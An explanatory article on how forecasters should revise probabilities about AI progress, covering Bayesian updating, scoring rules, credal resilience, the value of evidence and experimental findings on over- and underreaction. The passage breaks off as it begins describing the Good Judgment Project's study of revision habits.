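# Revising forecasts about AI as results come in: short feedback loops, flexible opinions and the risk of overcorrection

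## What it means to hold a forecast loosely

Forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting probabilities or dates on outcomes that nobody has yet observed, such as when AI systems will do scientific research unaided or how much harm they will cause. Researchers, companies and governments make such forecasts because they have to act before they know the outcomes. In the strict sense, a forecast is a stated probability or number for an outcome that people will later observe. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, and someone who holds a forecast loosely changes their credence a good deal when new evidence comes in. The reasoning for this is older than the debate about AI and comes mostly from statistics, the philosophy of probability and business forecasting.

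### Why the large questions are hard to test

Someone might estimate in 2026 that there is a 20% chance AI systems will do most AI research without human direction by the end of 2035. They will wait nine years to find out whether it happens. By then, the decisions that depended on the forecast, such as what to study and which laws to pass, will have been made, and any flaw in the forecaster's method will have gone uncorrected and affected all of them.

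The automation of research also happens at most once, so forecasts of it can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count the wet ones, and if there were 40, something is wrong with the method. But if research is automated by 2035, someone who gave that a 20% chance can point out that one-in-five events do occur, and someone who said 80% could offer much the same defence if it isn't. The outcome counts somewhat in favour of whoever gave it the higher probability, but one outcome is hardly enough to tell skill from luck.

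The wording of a forecast can also be ambiguous. "Most AI research" could refer to working hours, published papers or the ideas that turned out to matter, and "no person directing the work" could still allow for a manager who only approves the budget. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, is more ambiguous still, because its users disagree about which work counts and how well the system must do it. Two forecasters whose dates for AGI are ten years apart may expect the same events in between. Forecasts of disaster are also hard to check because they can prompt precautions. If a decade then passes without disaster, that is as consistent with a warning that helped prevent one as with a false alarm.

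### The feedback loop

In 2013 the psychologist Philip Tetlock was running a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. He told Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, that one of its questions was whether North Korea would attempt to launch a multistage rocket between January and September of that year. Saffo thought the question trivial and said people wanted to know how the whole crisis would turn out. Tetlock tells the story in his book *Superforecasting*. Cedric Chin quotes the passage at length in *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well*, an essay for his business publication, Commoncog.

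Tetlock granted that nobody can score a question like Saffo's, so he suggested breaking it into smaller questions that can be scored. For example, will North Korea test another nuclear device, fire artillery at the South, or turn down talks? Each "yes" makes a bad ending a little more likely, and enough of these answers together suggest an answer to the large question. He called this Bayesian question clustering. It was more a proposal than a finding, because the clusters in his tournament had arisen as events unfolded, and he left it to later research to find out how well such clusters answer the large question.

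Small questions like these, which resolve soon and bear on a question that resolves later, are called proxy questions. They make possible a feedback loop of predicting, observing, scoring and revising. The loop is tight when one cycle takes weeks or months. The following example shows one cycle for the question about AI research, using invented numbers.

1. A forecaster writes down the large question and her credence: 20% that AI systems do most AI research undirected by the end of 2035.
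2. She chooses proxy questions. One of them concerns AI agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a long task by themselves: before 30 June, will an agent reproduce the main results of at least 20 out of 40 newly published machine-learning papers without human help? She names the papers, the deadline and the person who will judge.
3. She states a probability. If research really is on course for automation by 2035, she thinks the agent has an 80% chance of passing; if not, 40%. Weighting these by her 20% and 80% gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, so her forecast is 48%.
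4. The question resolves. By 30 June the agent has reproduced 23 papers, and the answer is yes.
5. She scores the 48%.
6. She revises the 20%.

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Her score is (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.) Squaring penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who gives 95% to something that then fails to happen scores 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 60%. The score also rewards candour, since a person who believes 48% gets the best expected score by stating 48%.

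Her score of 0.27 is slightly worse than she would get by always answering 50%, but it is almost no evidence about her skill. Only the average over dozens of questions begins to measure skill, and that skill is predicting the results of AI tests half a year ahead. The weakest part of the method is that her revision of the large credence depends on the two conditional guesses in step 3, the 80% and the 40%, which no resolution scores directly. A person could have an excellent record on proxy questions and still be wrong about what they imply for 2035.

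### How far one result should move a credence

Bayes's rule gives the size of the revision. In its odds form, the odds on a claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The agent's success was twice as probable in a world on course for automation (80%) as in a world that is not (40%), so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 4, or 1 to 2, and the credence rises to 33%. If the agent had failed, the ratio would have been 20% divided by 60%, or one third. The odds would have dropped to 1 to 12 and the credence to about 8%.

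How impressive the result looks does not affect this calculation. Suppose a colleague who also starts at 20% thinks that agents will soon reproduce papers whatever happens to research as a whole, and puts the two conditional probabilities at 80% and 75%. Her ratio is 1.07, so she moves from 20% to 21%. The two of them accept the same result and the same rule, but disagree about how much reproducing somebody else's paper has to do with deciding what to investigate. Discussing that will be more productive than arguing about whether 23 out of 40 is a lot.

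Because ratios multiply, Tetlock's clusters can justify large revisions, but they can also mislead. A second result with a ratio of 2 would take the first forecaster from 33% to 50%, and a third would take her to 67%. But she has to judge each ratio given the results she already has. If a single strong model raises three benchmark scores in the same week, the second and third increases were nearly certain given the first. If she counted all three at full weight, she would reach 67% on evidence that may justify little more than 33%.

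*Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast* (Nova, 2007) quotes Saffo's rule that a good deal of "interlocking weak information" deserves more trust than one or two strong items. He also warns there against relying on a single piece of seemingly strong information because it supports a conclusion already reached. The advice is sound as long as the weak signals come from different sources, because signals that interlock due to a shared cause amount to one signal.

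### Credence and resilience

A person's credence in a claim does not show how much new evidence would change that credence. *Credal resilience*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives a version of the usual example, which compares two coins. Someone has flipped coin A thousands of times and found it fair. Coin B may have a bias, but nobody knows in which direction. The reasonable credence in heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads several times in a row, the credence for coin B should rise and the credence for coin A should barely change. A credence is called resilient if new evidence changes it little.

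The beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, quantifies the difference. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. The credence in heads is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and each new toss adds one to *a* if it lands heads or to *b* if it lands tails. Under Beta(1, 1), every possible bias is equally plausible, while Beta(100, 100) describes someone who has already seen many tosses, split evenly between heads and tails.

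| Prior | Credence in heads | After three heads | After three tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Beta(100, 100) | 50% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 92.3% | 69.2% |
| Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 90.0% | 89.7% |

A person holds a view loosely when their credence has low resilience, meaning that new evidence would change it a lot. This can be true at any level of credence. The person with the Beta(9, 1) prior is 90% sure of heads but drops 21 points after three tails, while the person with the Beta(100, 100) prior sounds undecided at 50% but would barely move after the same three tails. People arguing about AI often confuse credence with resilience. Someone who says "I really don't know, 50-50" may have an open mind or may have settled on the opinion that nobody can know. The only way to tell is to ask what evidence would change their number and by how much.

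Resilience also grows as evidence accumulates. After three heads the Beta(1, 1) person holds a Beta(4, 1), and a fourth head moves her from 80% to 83%. That is 3 points, compared with 17 for the first head. Someone whose estimate still jumped with every toss after two hundred tosses would be ignoring the earlier ones. So forecasters should hold a forecast loosely when they have little evidence and more firmly as they get more, unless they have reason to think the coin has changed. With AI they sometimes do, for instance when developers adopt a new way of training their systems, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about how much of the old record still applies.

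Low resilience can come from a person's prior as well as from thin evidence, as a talk quoted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* points out. The speaker concludes that between two charity projects that look equally good, it is often better to back the one with less evidence behind it, because trying it out will teach more. According to the EA Forum entry, too, information is usually worth more to a person whose credence is less resilient, since it is more likely to change her mind.

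### Why evidence is worth having

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse may have one chance of winning given what the bettor knows about the jockey and another given everything she knows, and both figures may be correct relative to their evidence. I. J. Good replied ten years later in a three-page note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage's 1954 treatise on statistics.

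Good proved that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing never lowers her expected utility by making it. (Expected utility is the value of an act's possible results, averaged with their probabilities as weights.) If she chooses now, she must pick one act to cover every case. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each possible finding, and she is still at liberty to pick the old one each time. In symbols, with findings E₁, E₂ and so on, and acts A₁, A₂ and so on:

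Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side of the inequality is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to taxes. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on all fifty US states or give each state the regime that suits it best, and the second plan cannot yield less than the first. Torsell notes that the two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever is observed.

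In the AI research example, suppose a foundation can fund a project that is worth 3 units if research is on course for automation by 2035 and loses 1 unit if it is not. At a credence of 20%, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 units, so the foundation declines. Now suppose it can wait for the June test without losing anything. There is a 48% chance of a pass, which would raise its credence to 33% and the project's expected value to ⅓ of a unit, so it would fund the project. After a failure it would decline. The option to wait is therefore worth 0.48 × ⅓ = 0.16 units, compared with zero for deciding now.

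This result depends on several assumptions. The observation must take no money or time and involve no lost opportunity, a condition that following AI news doesn't meet. Making the observation must not affect whether the acts succeed. The agent must update by Bayes's rule and then choose what maximises expected utility. The result also concerns only expected utility, judged by what the agent believes beforehand, so a racing tip that is worth hearing can still point to the wrong horse.

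Philosophers have built cases in which one of these conditions fails. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first learn for free who the villain is. She does better not to find out, because knowing would spoil the novel, which she prefers. Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. An observer who looks at it can tell the hand's position only to within one step. If it points at 53, she can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Every even position likewise makes her two-thirds confident of odd. If she were offered bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she would buy neither before looking, but after looking she would always buy the losing one.

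The clock case depends on a disputed claim about what a person learns from a blurred glance, as Ahmed and Salow admit, but it still has a practical lesson for forecasters. The trouble arises because the observer cannot tell exactly which evidence she has received. A forecaster who uses a proxy question with written criteria knows whether the answer was "yes" or "no", but a general feeling that the latest model is remarkably good is more like the glance at the clock. Ordinary doubt about a result, such as a suspicion that a model had seen the test questions in training, is less of a problem, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on uncertain information using a rule Richard Jeffrey devised for that purpose.

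For AI forecasts, the most important assumption is that people update correctly. If the foundation's project instead gained 1 unit or lost 1, no result of the June test should lead to funding, since even a pass would leave the credence at 33%. But if the staff treated a pass as having a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 2, their credence would jump to 71% and they would fund the project. At the correct credence, they would then lose a third of a unit on average. A pass has a 48% chance, so they would lose 0.16 units in expectation by waiting for the test, and would do better to ignore it. Good's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that new evidence helps people who overreact. Experimenters have measured both overreaction and underreaction.

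Bayesian updating also requires today's credence to equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by their probabilities. This is often called conservation of expected evidence. The forecaster expects to move to 33.3% with probability 0.48 and to 7.7% with probability 0.52, which gives a weighted average of 20%, her starting credence. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay on the rationality website Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. One toss in twenty will look like evidence against that hypothesis, and someone who believes it should then lower their confidence a little and wait for more evidence. Someone who is nearly sure of the next result can become only slightly more confident if it comes, and must become much less confident if it doesn't.

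A person who gives 2040 as her median date for some level of AI, and adds that every new release will no doubt pull the date earlier, breaks this rule and contradicts herself. If she expects to say 2036 next year, she should say something close to 2036 now. A careful forecaster can make several revisions in the same direction by chance, but if she could see them coming, she was revising too little each time.

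### Strong opinions, weakly held

In Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998), Saffo gave his motto for changing one's mind quickly as "Strong opinions weakly held". He meant making the best estimate the information allows, then systematically trying to prove it wrong. Most people, he observed, take forever to reach an opinion and then defend it against any new evidence. In a July 2008 blog post, whose central paragraphs are reproduced in SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo*, he wrote that the quickest way to a useful forecast is often through "a sequence of lousy forecasts". The forecaster reaches a conclusion by intuition, looks for information that does not fit, forms a new hypothesis and then tries to disprove that one too. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk from the same year, Saffo (2008) summarizes the advice as "Assume you are wrong. And forecast often."

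A Bayesian would recognise much of this method, especially the frequent revision and the search for contrary evidence, but it does not assign numerical probabilities. Saffo saw his job as mapping the range of possible futures, and in the 1998 interview he called prediction "logically impossible", so he did not design his forecasts to be scored. One of his examples shows the drawback. He recalled that pundits in the late 1980s expected hypertext (text with links to other text) to arrive on CD-ROMs, but it came on the World Wide Web. Saffo counted this as a normal kind of surprise, with the general idea right and the details inverted. If the pundits had put separate probabilities on "households will use hypertext" and "they will buy it on disc", each would have had one good score and one bad one, and would have known which belief to revise.

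Chin argues in the Commoncog essay that the motto fails in use. He tried it between 2013 and 2016, partly in strategy meetings with his boss, and came away with two objections. The first is that people who know only the slogan use it as permission to argue a bad opinion loudly and, when the opinion proves wrong, remind everyone that they held it weakly. The second is that Saffo gives even careful readers no way to adjust for small pieces of evidence. Chin imagines a company that has decided to enter one corner of the market for self-service checkouts. Over some months, it sees hints of crowding, such as a competitor's brochure on a client's table. No single hint would justify dropping a strong opinion, and the method doesn't include a way to make a smaller change. So people keep their first view for as long as they can still believe the story behind it. Chin repeats Amos Tversky's joke that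 people have three settings for uncertainty (yes, no and maybe), and he thinks most people find it hard to swing from one strong opinion to another.

Chin's remedy at the time, taken from Tetlock, was to state a claim that could be settled by a set date, attach a percentage, and adjust the percentage as hints arrived. For the checkout market, that meant about 70%, to be checked again in September. He also found it helpful to ask people how much they would bet. Chin presents all of this as one manager's experience; the scored evidence on small, frequent revisions comes from Tetlock's tournaments. The second objection doesn't depend on data, because a person with only three levels of confidence cannot apply a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

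In April 2026 Chin added a note to the essay telling readers to ignore it. He now thought he could make the motto work by committing to an opinion and attaching explicit expectations that events can violate. This change draws on the Data-Frame Theory, which Gary Klein and three colleagues published in 2007 after research for the US Army, and which Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* presents. A frame is a story that organises the facts and determines which ones a person notices. In one of Klein's cases, a nurse was in charge of a premature baby whose monitor readings and blood pressure were normal, but who lay limp and barely responded to her mother. The nurse knew how this baby usually behaved, and she began to look for signs of infection well before the laboratory confirmed one.

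On this theory, experts and novices reason in the same way, but experts recover from a wrong frame sooner because their expectations are more specific, so they notice sooner when one fails. The theory also offers an explanation for the clinging that Chin had complained about. People build a frame on three or four facts at most, and a fact that supports one story is hard to reuse in another, so early mistakes are the hardest to undo. Chin also reports that in almost every natural setting Klein's group examined, people who deliberately kept an open mind did worse than experts who committed early. He leaves out the evidence and refers readers to the original papers. Applying this finding to AI would also need some care, because the nurse had watched the baby for days and had the laboratory's answer within hours, whereas nobody has watched research become automated before. Chin concedes that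 building the right expectations is the difficult part. His own test case is the claim that teams can produce complex, usable software with little human intervention after spending about six months refining the tools around an AI model. He is exploring that frame alongside his older one and has not committed to it.

An explicit expectation with a date and a percentage is a proxy question, which is where the two approaches meet. Suppose the forecaster's frame was that automated research is far off, and she wrote down beforehand that, if this was true, she expected fewer than 20 of the 40 papers by the end of June. A result of 23 violates that expectation, so Chin's revised method requires her to question the frame, when she might otherwise have explained the result away. How far she should then change her mind is a separate question. Klein's theory describes people who either keep a frame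 or replace it. Under Bayes's rule, with the ratio she gave in advance, she moves from 20% to 33% and still thinks her original view is more likely than not to be right.

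## Experiments on reacting too much and too little

The forecaster in the June example moved from 20% to 33% because she had written down a likelihood ratio and applied it correctly. Most people don't work that way, and researchers have long had conflicting evidence about whether they react too much or too little. Participants in laboratory experiments usually changed their minds too little, while surveys and share prices suggest that investors and professional forecasters often changed theirs too much. More recent experiments suggest that the same person can make both mistakes, depending on how strong the evidence is, how noisy and changeable its source is, and which question the person has to answer.

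### Weak and strong evidence

When a candidate does well in a new poll, a voter knows that the candidate's chances have risen but may have little idea by how much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) models this situation. A person in the model knows which way to update but can only roughly estimate how strong the evidence is. Because she knows her estimate is rough, she adjusts it towards the strength she would expect of ordinary news. If she can't judge strength at all, she treats all evidence as moderately strong, so she updates too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Someone who judges strength better makes the same kind of errors, but smaller ones.

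The strength of evidence, S, is the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a strength of zero. With some further assumptions about how people's estimates scatter, the average perceived strength is

perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 a person reacts to everything alike, and as β approaches 1 her reactions approach Bayes's rule.

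Augenblick and colleagues first tested this on 500 people online. A computer chose one of two decks at random, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and showed participants the suit of one card from it. They then gave the probability of each deck. If spades make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple one, participants who see a spade should raise their probability for green from 50% to 60%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward, and the more common suit made up anywhere from just over 50% to 95% of the deck. Each participant judged 12 draws.

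Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest draws as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted when the more common suit made up less than 64% of the deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 (0.64/0.36), and underreacted when it made up more. In a follow-up, another 500 people started from a probability of a half, a third or a quarter, and the switch came at 68%, a ratio of about 2.1. Earlier experimenters had mostly missed the overreaction because they used stronger evidence. The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed 21 papers of this type, and none of the experiments that showed participants a single draw used a share below 60%.

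The values that best fit the first experiment were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The table applies them to a person who starts at 20%, although the experiment's participants started at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Ratio as people treat it | Correct new credence | Typical new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.12 | 21% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 23% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71% | 57% |

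An error of one percentage point on a weak item hardly matters, but weak items arrive all the time and the errors add up. Five independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each, all pointing the same way, should move someone from 20% to 38%. If she takes them one at a time and overreacts to each by the usual amount, she ends at 46%. Reading them together might help a little, because participants reacted less to several draws seen at once than to one draw of the same total strength.

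Guessing decks from card counts is rather like a mathematics exam, so the researchers also recruited 500 basketball fans. The researchers described imaginary professional games, gave each fan the correct probability of a win at one moment, and asked for a new probability after each of the next four possessions. They compared the answers with those of a calculator built on records of past games. A basket is much weaker evidence about the winner in the first quarter than in the last. The fans knew this, but they gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the right weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the right weight. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at around the third quarter.

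The pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic, and it weakened with practice. In the first card experiment, it was also stronger among those who scored worse on a short reasoning test. These results fit the idea that people default to a moderate reaction when they can't tell how strong the evidence is. Some participants could also pay to see cards, and they bought too many weak draws and too few strong ones, given the value of the information. Augenblick and colleagues call that result suggestive. If it holds more widely, people who follow every AI announcement may be collecting the weak evidence they are most likely to overreact to.

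### When nobody knows the correct answer

In these experiments the researchers could calculate or estimate the right probability, but nobody can do that for the level of a share index in three months, let alone for the automation of research by 2035. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the right probability. They measure the movement of a credence as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

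Suppose a 20% credence resolves in one step. With probability 0.2 it rises to 100%, a squared change of 0.64, and with probability 0.8 it falls to 0%, a squared change of 0.04. Expected movement is therefore 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and ends at zero, so it falls by the same amount.

The equality follows from conservation of expected evidence. For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian's average p′ is p, so this product averages zero. The same holds for news that settles only part of a question. For the forecaster's June test, expected movement and expected reduction are both 0.016. Her initial uncertainty was 0.16, so by her own numbers she should expect the test to remove only about a tenth of her uncertainty about 2035.

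Suppose someone's credence goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, 70% and back to 50%. Her movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, but her uncertainty is 0.25 at both ends, so it has not fallen.

One path like this is weak evidence of overreaction, because the equality holds only on average. A Bayesian's forecast can also move this much if later evidence happens to cancel strong early evidence. If the question then resolves, the last jump adds 0.25 and brings the total to 0.63, compared with an expected total of 0.25 for a Bayesian who starts at 50%. Movement is never negative, so at most 0.25/0.63, or 40%, of a Bayesian's paths could have that much, which is far too weak a limit to show that she is irrational. By the same argument, Augenblick and Rabin would need a movement above 5 to reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence from one path that starts at 50%. A tighter proof lowers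 the figure to 2.69. They also show that no single path, however little it moves, can prove underreaction.

The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin pooled the records of tournament forecasters and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. Even a pooled result does not identify the cause, since people who forget their earlier evidence also revise their forecasts too much.

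The test also works only for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's mean date for some level of AI goes from 2040 to 2032 and then to 2038. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian could produce any such sequence of means, because large swings are normal if the range of possible dates is wide enough. To test her updating, they would also need to know how uncertain she was at each stage. Published forecasts that give only a central date don't include that uncertainty.

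Augenblick and colleagues used the test on two kinds of market, treating prices as the traders' shared beliefs. One data set covered more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 matches in five sports. The other covered options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. An option's value depends on where the index stands at expiry, so option prices imply probabilities for different levels. The researchers couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left as a stand-in. Today's news is usually much more informative about the index tomorrow than about the index in three months.

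In all five sports, beliefs moved too much early in the match and too little for most of the later part. In basketball the change came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched, and in the options market roughly ten trading days before expiry. Augenblick and Rabin had earlier found that movement and uncertainty reduction roughly balanced over whole matches on the same betting exchange, so an average can hide errors in both directions. The market results show the pattern among people with money at stake, but they are weaker evidence about its cause than the card experiments, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

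News about AI in 2026 is mostly weak evidence about 2035, so if the pattern in these studies carries over, people will tend to overreact to it when forecasting 2035. They may react too little to it on a proxy question that closes next week. However, nobody in the studies traded on anything nine years away, and the options data covered only the last 100 trading days before expiry.

### Noise and change

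*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) uses experiments to study why people see changes that haven't happened and miss changes that have. It opens with a cautionary example of each. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers turn to an X-ray method of making semiconductors and moved its own resources the same way, but the industry did not switch. In the 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market.

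In the first experiment, 40 participants watched a computer draw balls from an urn in which most balls were red. Before each draw, the computer could switch permanently to an urn in which most were blue. After each of the ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The majority colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The screen displayed these figures throughout.

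The same ball can justify very different conclusions, depending on the mix of colours in the urns and the chance of a switch. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the urns are 60% and 40% blue and the chance of a switch is 2%, the odds that the switch has happened are 2/98 × 60/40, or a probability of 3%. If the urns are 90% and 10% blue and the chance is 20%, the odds are 20/80 × 90/10, or a probability of 69%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would attend mainly to the colour of the ball and adjust too little for the system that produced it, which they call system neglect. This should make people overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact when signals are clear and change is common.

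The first experiment supports this only in relative terms. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the noisiest and most stable condition, the correct response to a blue ball was a median rise of 5.6 percentage points, but participants gave 2.2. In the clearest and least stable condition, the correct rise was 23.1 points and they gave 11.6. The shortfall in points was much larger in the clearest and least stable condition, as predicted, but it was slightly smaller as a share of the correct change. Massey and Wu's statistical model, fitted to all the answers, showed the expected neglect of both features.

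Their other two experiments give clearer support. In the second, 32 students saw sequences that Massey and Wu had chosen so that the correct final probability was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every condition. Their answers still tended to be too high when the system was noisy and stable, and too low when it was clear and unstable. Errors near the ends of the probability scale cannot explain this pattern, because the correct answers were all near the middle. In the third, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch to the blue urn was more likely than not. Instead, they waited until the probability of a switch averaged 90% in the clear, unstable condition, but predicted blue when it averaged only 11% in the noisy, stable one.

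Someone tracking a number, such as the score of the best AI model on a monthly test, has a similar problem. Suppose the true value drifts at random between observations with variance q, and each observation misses the true value by a random error with variance r. After many observations, the variance of her uncertainty just before a new one settles at

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

and the weight she should give to the newest observation is P/(P + r). Each observation cuts the variance from P to Pr/(P + r) and the next drift adds q back, so P is the value at which the two effects balance. Engineers know this weight as the steady-state gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects.

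With q = 1 and r = 10, the weight is 0.27. The true value changes slowly and the measurements are poor, so most of a surprising result is probably error. If her estimate was 50 and the new score is 60, she should move to 52.7. With q = 10 and r = 1, the weight is 0.92. The true value changes quickly and the measurements are good, so old data soon go out of date, and she should move to 59.2. A person who always assumes that drift and noise are equal would use a weight of 0.62 and move to 56.2 both times. That 6.2-point change is more than twice the correct one in the first case and about two-thirds of it in the second.

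Massey and Wu's participants were given the relevant figures and still underused them. An AI forecaster has to estimate both r and q herself. Repeating a test on an unchanged model gives some idea of r, but q is harder to estimate because the pace of progress can itself change. The formula also assumes that drift has no direction. Because test scores tend to rise over time, she would have to apply it to departures from the trend.

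Practice has limited benefits. Participants in the first urn experiment were told after every sequence when the switch had happened, but they seemed to improve only during the first quarter of the session. Li, Massey and Wu (2013) compared 12 environments in *Learning to detect change* and found significant improvement in some and virtually none in others. The improvement depended largely on how consistent the feedback was. A forecaster who gets feedback every few weeks may therefore learn little if similar judgments are often followed by different results.

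### Inferring a cause and forecasting the next result

People mostly underreacted when Massey and Wu asked for the probability of a switch, but when asked to predict the next colour, they changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. Massey and Wu suggest that a person can change a probability slightly but has to change a yes-or-no prediction all at once. Fan, Liang and Peng (*The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, 2022) found a similar contrast when both answers were numbers on the same scale.

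Their participants saw one month's share-price growth for an imaginary firm. Good firms grew by 100 on average and bad firms by 0, with random variation around both. In one part of the experiment participants gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast its growth in the next month. The two answers should match. For example, a firm with a 57% chance of being good has an expected growth of 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 0 = 57.

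When participants inferred the type of firm, 61% of their answers underreacted and 24% overreacted. When they forecast growth from the same information, 40% underreacted and 53% overreacted. The difference came largely from shortcuts. Suppose good and bad firms are equally common, the random variation has a standard deviation of 100, and a firm grows by 80. The correct answers are about a 57% chance that the firm is good and a growth forecast of about 57. In the inference task, 30% of answers repeated the starting probability, which here would be 50%. In the forecasting task, 21% of answers were what participants would give if they were certain of the likelier type, which here would be 100. Another 12% repeated the latest growth figure, here 80.

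Fan and colleagues think people base their answer on whichever number on the screen most resembles it. Last month's growth resembles next month's growth but not a probability. When the researchers reworded the forecasting question to reduce that resemblance, the gap disappeared. Showing participants their own inference answers while they made the forecasts had little effect, even though most could do the remaining arithmetic.

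Both tasks occur in the feedback loop for AI. Predicting the next model's score on a test is a forecast of the next result, while judging whether research is on course to be automated is an inference about what lies behind the results. After a striking release, a person might raise her forecast for the next score too much and her credence in automation too little, and only the first error would show up when her forecasts were scored. Fan and colleagues' result is a reason to write down a separate number for each question and work out what each implies about the other, though they didn't test forecasts about AI.

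The number of possible answers also matters. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) showed people a ball drawn from one of several bags and asked how likely it was to have come from each. Participants generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but with three, a majority overreacted at every signal strength tested, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11. The researchers' explanation is that people cannot attend to every possibility at once, so they concentrate on the one that best fits the evidence. In one of their examples, a share price is equally likely to belong to any of five assets, whose chances of rising are 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. If the price rises, the probability that it belongs to the best asset should increase only from 20% to 28%, because the middling assets could easily have risen too.

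Ba and colleagues also found that people overreacted to surprising evidence even with two bags, when one bag was more likely from the start. Augenblick and colleagues regard this work as complementary to theirs, and their own model covers only questions with two possible answers, whereas a question about an arrival date has many. If a major AI release is strong evidence about that date, the card experiments give some reason to expect people to revise their forecasts too little, while the experiments with three or more bags suggest that they will revise them too much.

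## The Good Judgment Project: frequent, small revisions

The experiments described so far used cards, urns and imaginary firms. The richest evidence on how people revise forecasts about real events comes from the IARPA tournament in which Tetlock asked about North Korea's rockets. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015.

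The project recruited volunteers through mailing lists, blogs and the press. In each of four seasons of nine or ten months, it asked them more than 100 questions, such as whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. Forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked until a question resolved. The project scored each forecaster's current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores, so a correct revision improved the score more the earlier it came.

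After each season, the most accurate 2% of forecasters became superforecasters and joined small teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

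### Three habits of revision

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 of the project's forecasters, all of whom worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The researchers separately measured how often people revised their forecasts, how large each revision was, and how often they re-entered the same number.

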